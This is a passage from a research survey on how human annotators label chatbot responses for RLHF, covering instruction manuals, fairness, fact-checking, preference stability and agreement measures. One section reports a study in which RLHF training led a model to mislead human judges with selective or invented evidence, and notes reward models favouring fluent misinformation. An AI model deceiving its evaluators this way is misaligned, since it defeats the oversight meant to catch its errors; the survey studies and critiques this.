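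The red-teaming instruction to choose the more harmful response also led to steadily worse exchanges, because the conversation continued from whichever response the annotator chose. These exchanges are useful for exploring bad behaviour, but they teach the model less about how to handle a difficult request well. Bai and colleagues advised other developers to have annotators choose the better response instead.

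OpenAI's evaluation manual put harmlessness first, but told annotators to prefer the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes areas such as medicine or law. A hidden tracker is more than slightly harmful, so the refusal ranks higher. If the tracking answer had left out how to hide the icon, an annotator could fairly call the difference slight and reverse the ranking, so even with a manual this detailed, the label depends on how the annotator interprets "slightly".

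Safe RLHF has annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The developers, rather than the annotators, then decide how much harm to allow, which makes the priority between the two explicit and easy to change. Sparrow asks annotators to report violations of a list of rules, so its safety judgments depend on what the list covers. If no rule covers spying on people, for example, annotators have no violation to report, and only their ordinary preference between the two responses counts.

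### What newer datasets ask

Most companies disclose little about their feedback, so public datasets are a better guide to recent practice. In two of these datasets, annotators answered more precise questions than in the early projects.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a Google dataset in which 637 people judged 1,000 AI-generated images along with their prompts. Annotators rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. They could answer "unsure" if they didn't understand a cultural reference, mark the kind of harm (bias, explicit or violent content) and explain their rating in their own words.

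A single question about safety leaves annotators to guess whether developers want them to judge harm to themselves or harm to others. Asking about each separately removes that ambiguity. Someone who isn't bothered by an image mocking a religion they don't follow can say so and still report that believers would be hurt. On average, annotators rated harm to themselves lower than harm to others, and demographic groups differed less when judging harm to others.

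The second dataset is *OpenSafeIntent*, a test for finished models in which an AI model does the grading. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, have one AI grader score how well a response does the requested task, ignoring safety, and another score how harmful it is. They rescale helpfulness to a number $H$ between 0 and 1 and reduce safety to $S$, which is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The combined score is

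$$U = S \times H$$

The tracking answer might get full marks for helpfulness, but it is unsafe, so its combined score is 0. The refusal is safe but doesn't help with the task, so it also scores 0. These equal scores don't reflect that refusing is better than providing a hidden tracker, which is one reason to report safety separately, as the researchers do. A third response, which explains how couples can share their locations with each other and how owners can find a lost phone, might get two thirds of the marks for helpfulness and a combined score of 0.67.

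In tests with ambiguous requests, models that gave this third kind of response, turning the request into a safer task and answering that, were much less likely to produce something unsafe than models that discussed the original topic in general terms. The general answers left out step-by-step details but often still gave useful information about weak points. Telling human annotators to favour "high-level" answers to risky questions would therefore reward the wrong responses.

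Uppaal and colleagues also question judging requests one at a time. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. Models with similar average safety differed in how often they were safe on all three versions. For example, a model that is safe in 80% of its responses could be safe on all three versions in 80% of sets, if its failures all fall in the same sets, or in only 40%, if each failure falls in a different set. An annotator who sees only one version can't tell whether the model is responding to the user's apparent intent or just to an alarming word.

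### How much the instructions leave to the annotator

Annotators have to use their own judgment whenever general principles conflict or don't apply to the case. Buyl and colleagues call this "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges. They measured it in the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data and in the Peking University dataset.

They took 21 principles from an earlier project called Collective Constitutional AI, including "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of responses, GPT-4o decided which response fitted each principle better, or that neither did. This sorts the pairs into three groups:

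- In a consensus, at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.
- In a conflict, at least two principles favour different responses.
- In a case of indifference, no principle favours either response.

The phone request is a conflict, because helpfulness favours the tracking answer and respect for privacy favours the refusal. The researchers estimate the priority of each principle from many such choices by annotators. If annotators side with privacy in 70 of 100 conflicts with helpfulness, the method gives privacy a priority about 0.85 higher than helpfulness. The calculation uses the same logistic function as the Bradley–Terry model, but compares principles instead of responses.

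Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In Anthropic's data, annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, as one would expect from people looking for harm. Annotators did not favor any single principle in every conflict.

More surprisingly, annotators went against the principles in 28.9% of the consensus pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of those in the Peking University data, even though the principles should have settled these choices. For the university's separate labels, the figures were 14.0% for safety and 20.0% for helpfulness. The helpfulness figure is easy to explain, since a response can be more helpful and still break several principles about harm.

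Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The annotators had never seen the 21 principles, and a consensus may rest on a single principle that the annotator reasonably considered unimportant. GPT-4o's judgements may also be wrong. Two other AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, went against its consensus in 9.3% and 15.6% of the Anthropic pairs, so some of the human "arbitrariness" probably comes from GPT-4o. The researchers acknowledge that deciding whether a response is cruel also takes discretion.

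The more specific instructions for the Peking University data may explain its lower figure, but the two datasets also differ in their requests, responses and annotators, so the comparison is only suggestive. An experiment that gave similar people different instructions for judging the same pairs would be much more informative.

Using AI annotators doesn't remove the discretion. In a description of Constitutional AI that Buyl and colleagues quote, Anthropic said that the judging model drew one principle at random for each comparison. For the phone request, the tracking answer may win if the model draws a principle about helpfulness, but the refusal should win if it draws one about privacy. Over many comparisons, the priority given to privacy depends partly on how many principles on the list favour it, so adding three more principles about privacy would raise its priority even if nobody had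 explicitly ranked the principles.

### Asking about fairness

Annotators usually judge fairness as one kind of harm. For InstructGPT, they marked whether an output denigrated a protected class. For DICES, a 2023 Google dataset, they answered questions about unfair bias as part of rating the safety of chatbot conversations. In DIVE, "bias" is a type of harm that combines hate and stereotypes. All of these questions concern the content of a single output, which works for insults and stereotypes because annotators can see them in the output.

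Unequal treatment is harder to see. Suppose two nurses with the same experience ask what salary to request, one signing as Mark and the other as Mary. The chatbot writes two answers for each, suggesting $84,000 and $90,000 to Mark and $78,000 and $84,000 to Mary. If annotators find the higher figure more helpful, they choose $90,000 for Mark and $84,000 for Mary. Both choices are sensible, but neither shows that Mary is being advised to ask for $6,000 less than Mark. Even an annotator looking carefully for unfair bias would find nothing wrong with Mary's answers without also seeing Mark's.

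The usual training method can't recover the missing information. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to Mary's request wouldn't change any prediction. Comparisons within each request can't show whether the best answer to Mary's request is as good as the best answer to Mark's, however many of them annotators make.

Detecting this kind of unfairness requires comparing the answers to matched requests. Bai and colleagues filled sentences about 76 occupations with paired words such as "lady" and "gentleman", then compared the scores their reward model gave them. Scores varied at least as much between words for the same gender as between words for different genders, so the test found no clear gender bias. However, short template sentences cover only a small part of what a chatbot writes.

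InstructGPT's results fit the idea that annotators can correct what they can see. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the developers asked both models to be respectful. InstructGPT did not significantly improve on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which test for bias using sentences that differ in the people they mention. Other explanations are possible, such as a shortage of training requests in which bias could appear.

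Developers could show annotators both nurses' answers and ask whether the difference is justified. This would work for the salary example, but some differences are legitimate. A question about the risks of a medicine, for example, may need a different answer during pregnancy. The instructions would therefore have to explain what counts as a good reason. Other differences appear only across many responses. If a chatbot refuses 10% of one group's requests and 20% of another's, a tester needs about 200 requests from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level. An annotator can't see that gap in a pair of responses, so a planned audit of the finished model is a better way to find it.

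### Approving errors in good faith

Annotators may understand what truthfulness means but lack the time or knowledge to judge it. Bai and colleagues told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Annotators often preferred responses containing broken web links, which they could have checked with one click.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to catch. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, then asked annotators to mark factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google to check facts. They then checked a sample of about 60 responses in each style themselves.

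| Style of response | Annotators marked a factual error | The researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in assertive responses, where the annotators found the fewest. Cautious responses were generally shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The researchers checked few responses and knew what they were looking for, so their counts are an imperfect standard, but they found more than ten times as many errors in assertive responses as the annotators did. Telling annotators to check facts evidently didn't ensure that they did. One reason may be that they worked quickly. They received £0.60 for each pair and typically earned over £13 an hour, so they usually spent less than three minutes on two responses and a list of possible errors.

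Annotators gave little weight to errors when rating overall quality, even when they noticed them. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and another rate quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request reduced the rating most, and factual errors reduced it far less. Annotators also had trouble judging each criterion separately. When the researchers showed them a response written for a different request, they correctly called it irrelevant but also marked more factual errors in it, although the mismatch did not make its facts any less true.

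People who had just checked for a list of specific errors gave overall quality scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. Developers who want accuracy to count for more can therefore ask about it before asking for a preference. This helps only with errors that annotators can find, and preferences collected after a checklist aren't comparable with those collected without one.

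Reward models can learn the same weakness. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a question about how US presidential elections work. One response admitted ignorance and suggested searching the web. The other was a fluent explanation that said there were 270 electors, when there are 538. The reward model strongly preferred the fluent one. The researchers had written both responses, so the example may have been unlike anything in the training data. But in its other two confident mistakes on the same test, the model also preferred polished misinformation to an honest admission of ignorance.

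If annotators reward persuasive errors, training might teach a model to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's answers to questions about long stories. People had three minutes per answer, too little to read a whole story, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. They approved 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after RLHF with a reward model built for the task, although the model was hardly more accurate. It had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a similar experiment with computer programs, approval of wrong answers rose by 18.3 percentage points.

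A later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems with how the researchers had trained the model. Their code cut each story to 482 tokens (word fragments), about a tenth of the average length, so for most questions the model had not seen the part of the story that contained the answer. The reward model hadn't seen the story at all. Under these conditions, a model can do little except guess and argue well. When the reviewers supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose along with reward.

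The review doesn't entirely settle the matter. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three training set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. When they cut the stories again in their improved version, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The older model or the lack of reasoning must also have contributed to it. The original researchers replied that many companies cut long texts in training, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitated human judges who have no time to read it. That reasonably describes some bad pipelines, but the original paper had presented its method as standard practice. Its results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading.

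The criticism weakens the finding about people much less. Before RLHF, the evaluators approved 41% of the wrong answers, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, even though they were offered a bonus for accuracy. Wen and colleagues had recruited experienced readers, including teachers and editors. Annotators who work under similar limits will report many honest preferences for false answers, however the manual defines "truthful". They need more time, the relevant passage, or a question they can answer, such as whether a quotation appears in the source.

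### Detailed rules or the annotator's own judgement

Rules make annotators' reports easier to predict and audit. Buyl and colleagues argue that deciding whether a response helps with illegal activity takes less discretion than deciding which of two responses is "safer". If annotators misapply a rule, the developers can find the rule and rewrite it. Results from the early projects are consistent with this view. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's annotators agreed with the company's researchers about 63% of the time. However, these are different kinds of agreement, and OpenAI had also screened its annotators.

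The disadvantage is that everyone who follows the rules repeats any mistake in them. Suppose a manual leads to the right label in 75% of cases and five annotators follow it perfectly. They always agree, and their majority is right 75% of the time. Five people using their own judgement, each right 70% of the time and making independent errors, will often disagree, but their majority is right about 84% of the time. They know things the manual's writers didn't, and the vote combines some of that knowledge.

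This advantage holds only if developers collect several reports per pair, instead of the usual one, and the annotators' errors are reasonably independent. With a single annotator, the manual does better, 75% to 70%. The truthfulness studies show that errors often aren't independent. If a confident tone misleads most people in the same direction, their votes reinforce the error. For factual claims, a specific instruction to check each claim against a source is therefore likely to help more than extra opinions. For a question such as whether a joke would hurt the people it is about, a rule written by the developers leaves out what they could have learned from those people.

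The choice also depends on which of Coyne's roles annotators have. If they extend the company's judgement, they need a manual with a priority order. If they provide evidence, the company should define the question clearly and let them decide the answer. Anthropic's 2022 instructions left annotators to define the question as well as answer it, so two people could disagree because they saw the responses differently or because only one thought "helpful" included being brief.

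Developers can also collect both kinds of information. In the phone example, the form could ask whether either response breaks the privacy rule and then which response the annotator would choose if the rule didn't exist. If many annotators apply the rule correctly but would choose the other response without it, the developers learn that the rule is clear and that many of them disagree with it. A single preference report would show only that they chose the refusal.

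## Whether a report reflects a stable preference

An annotator can understand the question, follow the manual and still have no settled view of which of two goldfish poems is better. Survey researchers and psychologists studied the answers people give in this position long before anyone trained a chatbot, and proposed two explanations.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on a group of Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Answers were least stable on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and utilities, while party loyalties hardly changed. Ghafouri and colleagues start from this finding. People without an opinion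 often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and such answers are called non-attitudes.

Converse rejected a further possibility, that people were changing their minds, because answers from the first interview predicted those in the third about as well as answers from the second did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the second interview's answers should have predicted better. He proposed that a core of people held fixed opinions on each question and everyone else answered at random. On that account, 13 matches in 20 imply a core of only six people, who always repeat their answers, while half of the other 14 match by chance.

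The psychologist Paul Slovic offers a different explanation in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), which is that people often form a preference while answering. The article opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research best fits the third umpire's view.

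Much of that research concerns gambles, including some that Slovic and Lichtenstein offered in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet then asked a higher price to sell the riskier one. Slovic attributes this largely to the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the money on offer. Such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money.

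One team of economists listed 13 possible flaws in the psychologists' work on these reversals, corrected for them, and still found the reversals. Two later studies eliminated them by using markets in which participants repeated the task, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Annotators who compare chatbot responses seldom work under such conditions. The conflicts between their ratings and their direct choices have the same form as the casino reversals.

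Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information about what the annotator values, because it reflects considerations the annotator does care about. But a different question might have brought different considerations to mind. An annotator who first judges whether each goldfish poem is accurate may mark down the line about the fish's three-second memory. The same annotator may not think about the fish's memory at all if the first question is which poem is more fun to read aloud.

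### Four consistency tests

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four tests, all of which compare answers from the same annotator. The table applies them to an annotator who said the rhymed poem was more helpful.

| Test | What the annotator does | What a changed answer may mean | What the test can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item | Judges the same two poems again next week | The annotator has no view, or only a weak one | Whether they were careless or changed their mind |
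| Reword it | Answers "Which poem helps the user more?" | The wording is driving the answer | Anything, if the two versions ask different things |
| Reverse the order | Sees the poems with their positions swapped | The annotator favours a position | Whether a choice that survives the swap would survive a week |
| Compare related items | Judges other pairs of rhymed and unrhymed poems | The annotator has no general view about rhyme | Whether the poems differ in some other way that matters |

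For choices, the score on the first three tests is the share of items on which the annotator gives the same answer both times. For ratings from 0 to 100, the researchers suggest counting two scores within about 15 points of each other as the same. None of the tests can detect an annotator who consistently misreads the criterion.

The rewording test depends on the two versions being equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues rule out pairing "accurate" with "accurate and complete", which adds a second criterion. They allow a question about how harmful a prompt is to be paired with one about how dangerous it is. That seems too lenient, since an insult can be harmful without being dangerous, and a careful annotator might answer the two questions differently.

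Repeating an item looks simpler, but the result is surprisingly hard to interpret. If an annotator picks the rhymed poem with probability $p$ each time, and the occasions are independent, the chance $c$ of getting the same answer twice is

$$c = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Someone who picks the rhymed poem 75% of the time therefore repeats their answer only 62.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a lean of this size can be a real, weak preference worth training on, even though the answers look unreliable. The Bradley–Terry model can represent it as a score gap of about 1.1.

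The same formula shows a gap in Converse's argument. His 13 in 20 fits a public in which 30% have firm opinions and the rest toss coins, but it fits equally well if each person leans toward one answer and gives it 77% of the time. A third interview wouldn't help, because under both accounts 47.5% of people would answer the same way all three times. After four interviews, the figure would be 39% under the first account and 36% under the second, so it would take thousands of people to tell them apart. The difference matters for annotation because developers should try to remove the reports if most are coin tosses, but would discard information by doing so if most are weak preferences.

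### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Most preference datasets contain no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had rated in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points.

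| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Median rate per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The two columns can differ because the pooled rate counts every pair equally, while the median counts every annotator equally. For example, if one annotator was inconsistent on 2 of 20 pairs and two others were each inconsistent on 1 of 2, the pooled rate is 4 in 24, or 17%, but the median annotator's rate is 50%. In PluriHarms, nearly everyone rated the same seven pairs, so the two figures almost match.

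Weighting probably doesn't fully explain the much larger difference in PRISM. In an appendix to the paper, 54.9% of the 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold are inconsistent. That is so close to the median of 56.4% that the median probably comes from this larger pool and the 19.9% from a small selection of pairs.

A bigger problem is that many of the pairs aren't repeats, because the software matched prompts while PRISM annotators scored responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, annotators gave different scores to different responses, as they are supposed to. The larger pool shows signs of the same problem. Scores were inconsistent for 55% of pairs with near-identical prompts and 52% of pairs with less similar prompts. If annotators were contradicting themselves about the same thing,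 the rate should have been lower for closer matches.

The PluriHarms figure also includes differences that a good annotator should produce. In four of the seven pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher score. In one of these pairs, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the other asks for a more graphic version with injuries. By the criteria in the appendix, 106 of the 673 pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. The first analysis still counts these 106 among its 240 inconsistencies.

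The other three pairs, which the researchers judged equivalent, give a fairer estimate. In 29% of cases, ratings of these pairs differed by more than 15 points, and in 17% they differed by more than 30.

### The same exchange with different scores

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM pairs with the same prompt, response and chatbot. This left 44 cases, in which the scores differed by 35 points on average. They then sorted the cases by the most likely cause of the difference.

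| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

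People are unlikely to have strong and changing views about a routine greeting, so the scores of 10 and 100 may not measure anything. But an annotator could find the neutral answer about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another.

The 44 cases can't show how common such changes are. The researchers selected them because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the sample excludes identical exchanges that received similar scores. The cases also aren't independent. Three scores for one greeting make three pairs, so a single annotator probably accounts for three of the 44.

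The researchers acknowledge that the classification is their own interpretation. They coded each exchange for features such as its type of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, then used these codes to decide on a cause. They classified all 18 cases of small talk, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They treat this pattern as some support for their categories, but it follows largely from how they defined those categories.

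Ghafouri and colleagues also define non-attitudes differently from Converse. His respondents gave unstable answers to real political questions, on which anyone could have had an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues mostly reserve the term for content that gives people nothing to have an opinion about. An annotator who had never thought about Kanye West and answered at random would therefore count as constructing a preference. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, so this analysis offers little evidence about the judgements that are the paper's main concern.

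Some of the differences between scores may have been reasonable, because the matching covered the prompt and response but not the rest of the conversation. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same polite reply to a thank-you. The thank-you followed some investment advice, and someone who thought the advice was good the first time and poor the second could easily have scored the reply differently.

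### Reworded requests about a nuclear reactor

PluriHarms provides the clearest example of sensitivity to wording. One request asked for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and rapidly increase its reactivity while ignoring alarms. Another asked for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator gave the first request a harm rating of 100 and the second a rating of 0. Ghafouri and colleagues regard the requests as equivalent and conclude that the annotator was reacting to the wording.

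This annotator was extreme, but 24% of people scored the two reactor requests more than 30 points apart. The average score was 80 for the version with the alarms and 65 for the other. Random answers would have affected both versions equally, so annotators must have been responding to something in the text, perhaps the wording or a difference in meaning. "Maximise power" sounds like an engineering goal, while overriding the controls and ignoring alarms sounds like sabotage.

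Another equivalent pair, two requests about finding security flaws in an app, had almost the same average scores, 48 and 49, but 22% of annotators scored the two requests more than 30 points apart. These differences went in both directions and cancelled out, which looks more like inconsistent scoring by individuals than a shared reaction to a phrase. The remaining pair, two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, had large differences only 5% of the time. The questions asked for different facts, but both were obviously harmless, so nearly everyone scored them close to zero. With only three pairs, the overall rate depends heavily on one researcher's judgement of what counts as equivalent.

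### Whether inconsistent annotators change the labels

A contradiction matters less for training if it disappears when developers combine several people's answers. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of their ratings}}$$

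A ratio well below 1 means the annotator gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means those scores varied as much as scores for randomly chosen prompts. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest.

The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the high-ratio annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. According to the appendix, 17 labels changed when only low-ratio annotators served on the panels, and 11 changed when only high-ratio annotators did. The 18.6% appears to combine both counts. If so, filtering out the high-ratio annotators changed about 11% of labels.

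The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because it doesn't use repeated items. Five prompts about animals might range from mild teasing to torture. An annotator who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a high variance within the theme, while one who gives all five a 90 has none. By the ratio, the second annotator would probably count as more consistent, although the first paid more attention to how the prompts differ. The low-ratio group was also stricter, so it isn't surprising that a panel drawn from it labels some prompts differently.

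The result shows that the choice of annotators can change safety labels when panels are small, but not that the removed annotators were reporting noise. The researchers leave open whether filtering by this ratio would improve a reward model.

### Inattention and richer noise models

Carelessness could explain much of this. An annotator who gave 47 to a response that just repeated the prompt, and later gave it 1, probably didn't read it the first time. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the wording and the type of content. Passing a check shows only that someone was paying attention at that moment. The variation with wording is better evidence, since carelessness wouldn't push the average for one reactor request 15 points above the other. But it doesn't rule out individual mistakes, such as a slider left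 in the wrong place under a greeting.

Another objection is that developers can handle unstable answers with a better statistical model. One extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each annotator $a$ a reliability parameter $\beta_a$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_a(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With $\beta_a = 0$, the annotator's choices are random and the model learns nothing from them. With $\beta_a = 1$, the formula is the ordinary one. Other versions add parameters for individual items, so that some pairs can be noisier than others. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these tools but argue that a single scale of noisiness hides differences that matter, because an empty answer should be left out, while a constructed preference can be informative for a particular wording.

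The objection is strong for random answers, because a reliability parameter can reduce the influence of an annotator who answers at random, whatever the reason. It is weaker when annotators share a reaction to wording. If the phrase "ignoring alarms" makes a request sound worse to all of them, they all look reliable and the model learns the reaction as a preference. Developers could add a parameter for wording, but to estimate it they would need judgements on the same request in several wordings, which is the data that consistency tests collect.

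### Reasons for choices that annotators didn't make

If scores can't show whether a preference is real, asking annotators to explain their choices may not show it either. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can quite easily invent specific reasons for an answer they gave at random. In the original experiment, experimenters showed people two photographs of faces, asked which they preferred, and then secretly handed them the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

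*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this to chatbot responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After some choices, participants saw a single response on a new page, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected as better, and were asked for a reason. In four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 such trials and missed it, or at least didn't mention it, in the other 91%. Thirty-nine of the 50 never objected.

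The written reasons fall into four groups.

| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the response they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave only general praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

In one trial, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose a response that explained a link between the Devil and the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, citing its claim about the planet's brightness. AI models sorted the reasons into groups, with a manual check, and reviewers later moved 13 of them to other groups, so the share in each group is approximate.

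A plausible reason is therefore weak evidence that an annotator chose the response for that reason, or even that they chose it at all. In the undetected trials, the explanations were similar in length and timing to genuine ones, so a developer can't use either to screen them out. General praise doesn't help distinguish them either, because it would fit almost any response.

Written reasons can still help reviewers catch a misrecorded choice. In the 69 trials where the reasons fitted the original choice, a reviewer could have noticed that they didn't match the response on the page. Together with the 18 explicit objections, these trials make up 87 of the 200 swaps, or 44%. A developer worried about misrecorded clicks could use this check, but someone would have to read the reasons alongside both responses.

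Missing a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary. Participants saw many unfamiliar texts, and the page removed both the label and the competing response. A person can have a good reason for choosing one of two short answers and forget a moment later which one they chose. The 69 explanations that fitted the original choice suggest that participants often remembered something about why they had made it.

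Some people may also have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. In total, 40% showed some awareness of them, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine people described the swaps in the questionnaire but had never objected during the task. They may have assumed that the website had a fault, or that contradicting it would only cause trouble. Wu argues that whether they noticed makes no difference to training, because a silent annotator leaves the wrong label in place. That is true if a label has been swapped, but in ordinary annotation the system records the original click and nobody replaces it.

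A more direct test would be to show participants the same two responses later and ask them to choose again. Wu lists this as future work, and the paper's other experiments concern AI judges and deliberately corrupted labels. The paper's best hint that the choices themselves reflected weak preferences is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, hardly better than chance, although two people with firm preferences can also disagree.

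### Retests of the same two responses

Two studies from late 2026 asked people to repeat a judgement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

When annotators judged the same pairs again, they preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% (34 of 46) for pairs where they had originally found one response "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) for "slightly better". We would expect this difference if people have some idea of how strong their preferences are, but it is also partly a product of the scale. An annotator who moves one step from "slightly better" reaches "about the same" and counts as inconsistent, while one who moves one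 step from "much better" still prefers the same response.

With so few pairs, the difference between 74% and 59% could easily be chance, and the ten people who came back may have been more conscientious than the rest. Even so, they switched to the other answer or declared a tie in about a third of cases, although they were judging answers to their own questions and had a direct interest in which was better. Annotators who judge answers to strangers' requests have less reason to hold firm views.

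The other study, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found steadier answers. Eight people rated how similar pairs of chatbot responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw three pairs a second time in the same round, at least 12 items later and in reverse order. This gave 24 repeats for each of three questions.

| Question | Exactly the same rating | Within one point |
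|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

These ratings were judgments of whether two texts have similar headings and lists, not preferences. That is close to a question of fact, and people can answer it without deciding what they value. The repeats also came much sooner than three days later, so participants might have remembered their first rating. Counting ratings within one point of each other as consistent is also lenient. One point on a five-point scale is a quarter of its range, equivalent to 25 points out of 100, which would have counted as inconsistent in PRISM.

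Still, the study shows that low agreement between annotators doesn't mean that each one is answering at random. On overall similarity, two different annotators' ratings were within one point of each other 78% of the time, while annotators who rated a pair again were within one point of their first rating every time. An agreement statistic alone would make people with steady views that differ from everyone else's look unreliable, and a retest can correct that.

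Retests don't have to cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and preferably in a later session. In their example, five annotators each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per judgement, and 100 repeats per person add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person the minimum. But with 20 repeats, an annotator whose true consistency is 80% could easily score from 60% to 95%, so a test that short can identify only people who answer almost at random. With 100 repeats, the range narrows to roughly 72% to 88%.

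Developers then have to decide what to do with unstable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving out non-attitudes and improving the question when people are constructing preferences as they answer. A pair that many annotators judge inconsistently may involve only a trivial greeting, which the dataset can do without, or it may be a hard case in which both responses have real strengths and most people lean only slightly towards one. Removing every inconsistent pair would discard both kinds, and the reward model would learn mainly from easy cases.

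## Agreement between annotators and the causes of disagreement

Many projects ask several annotators to judge the same item and then check how often they agree, but few ask an annotator to judge an item twice. The agreement rate is easy to misread because people sometimes agree by chance, and when they disagree, the cause may be a mistake, a vague instruction or a real difference of opinion.

### Agreement beyond chance

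The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. With more than two annotators, it is the average over all pairs. This measure can make worthless labels look reliable, because two annotators who choose between each pair of poems by tossing a coin will agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

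$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator answered at random while keeping the same overall proportion of each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

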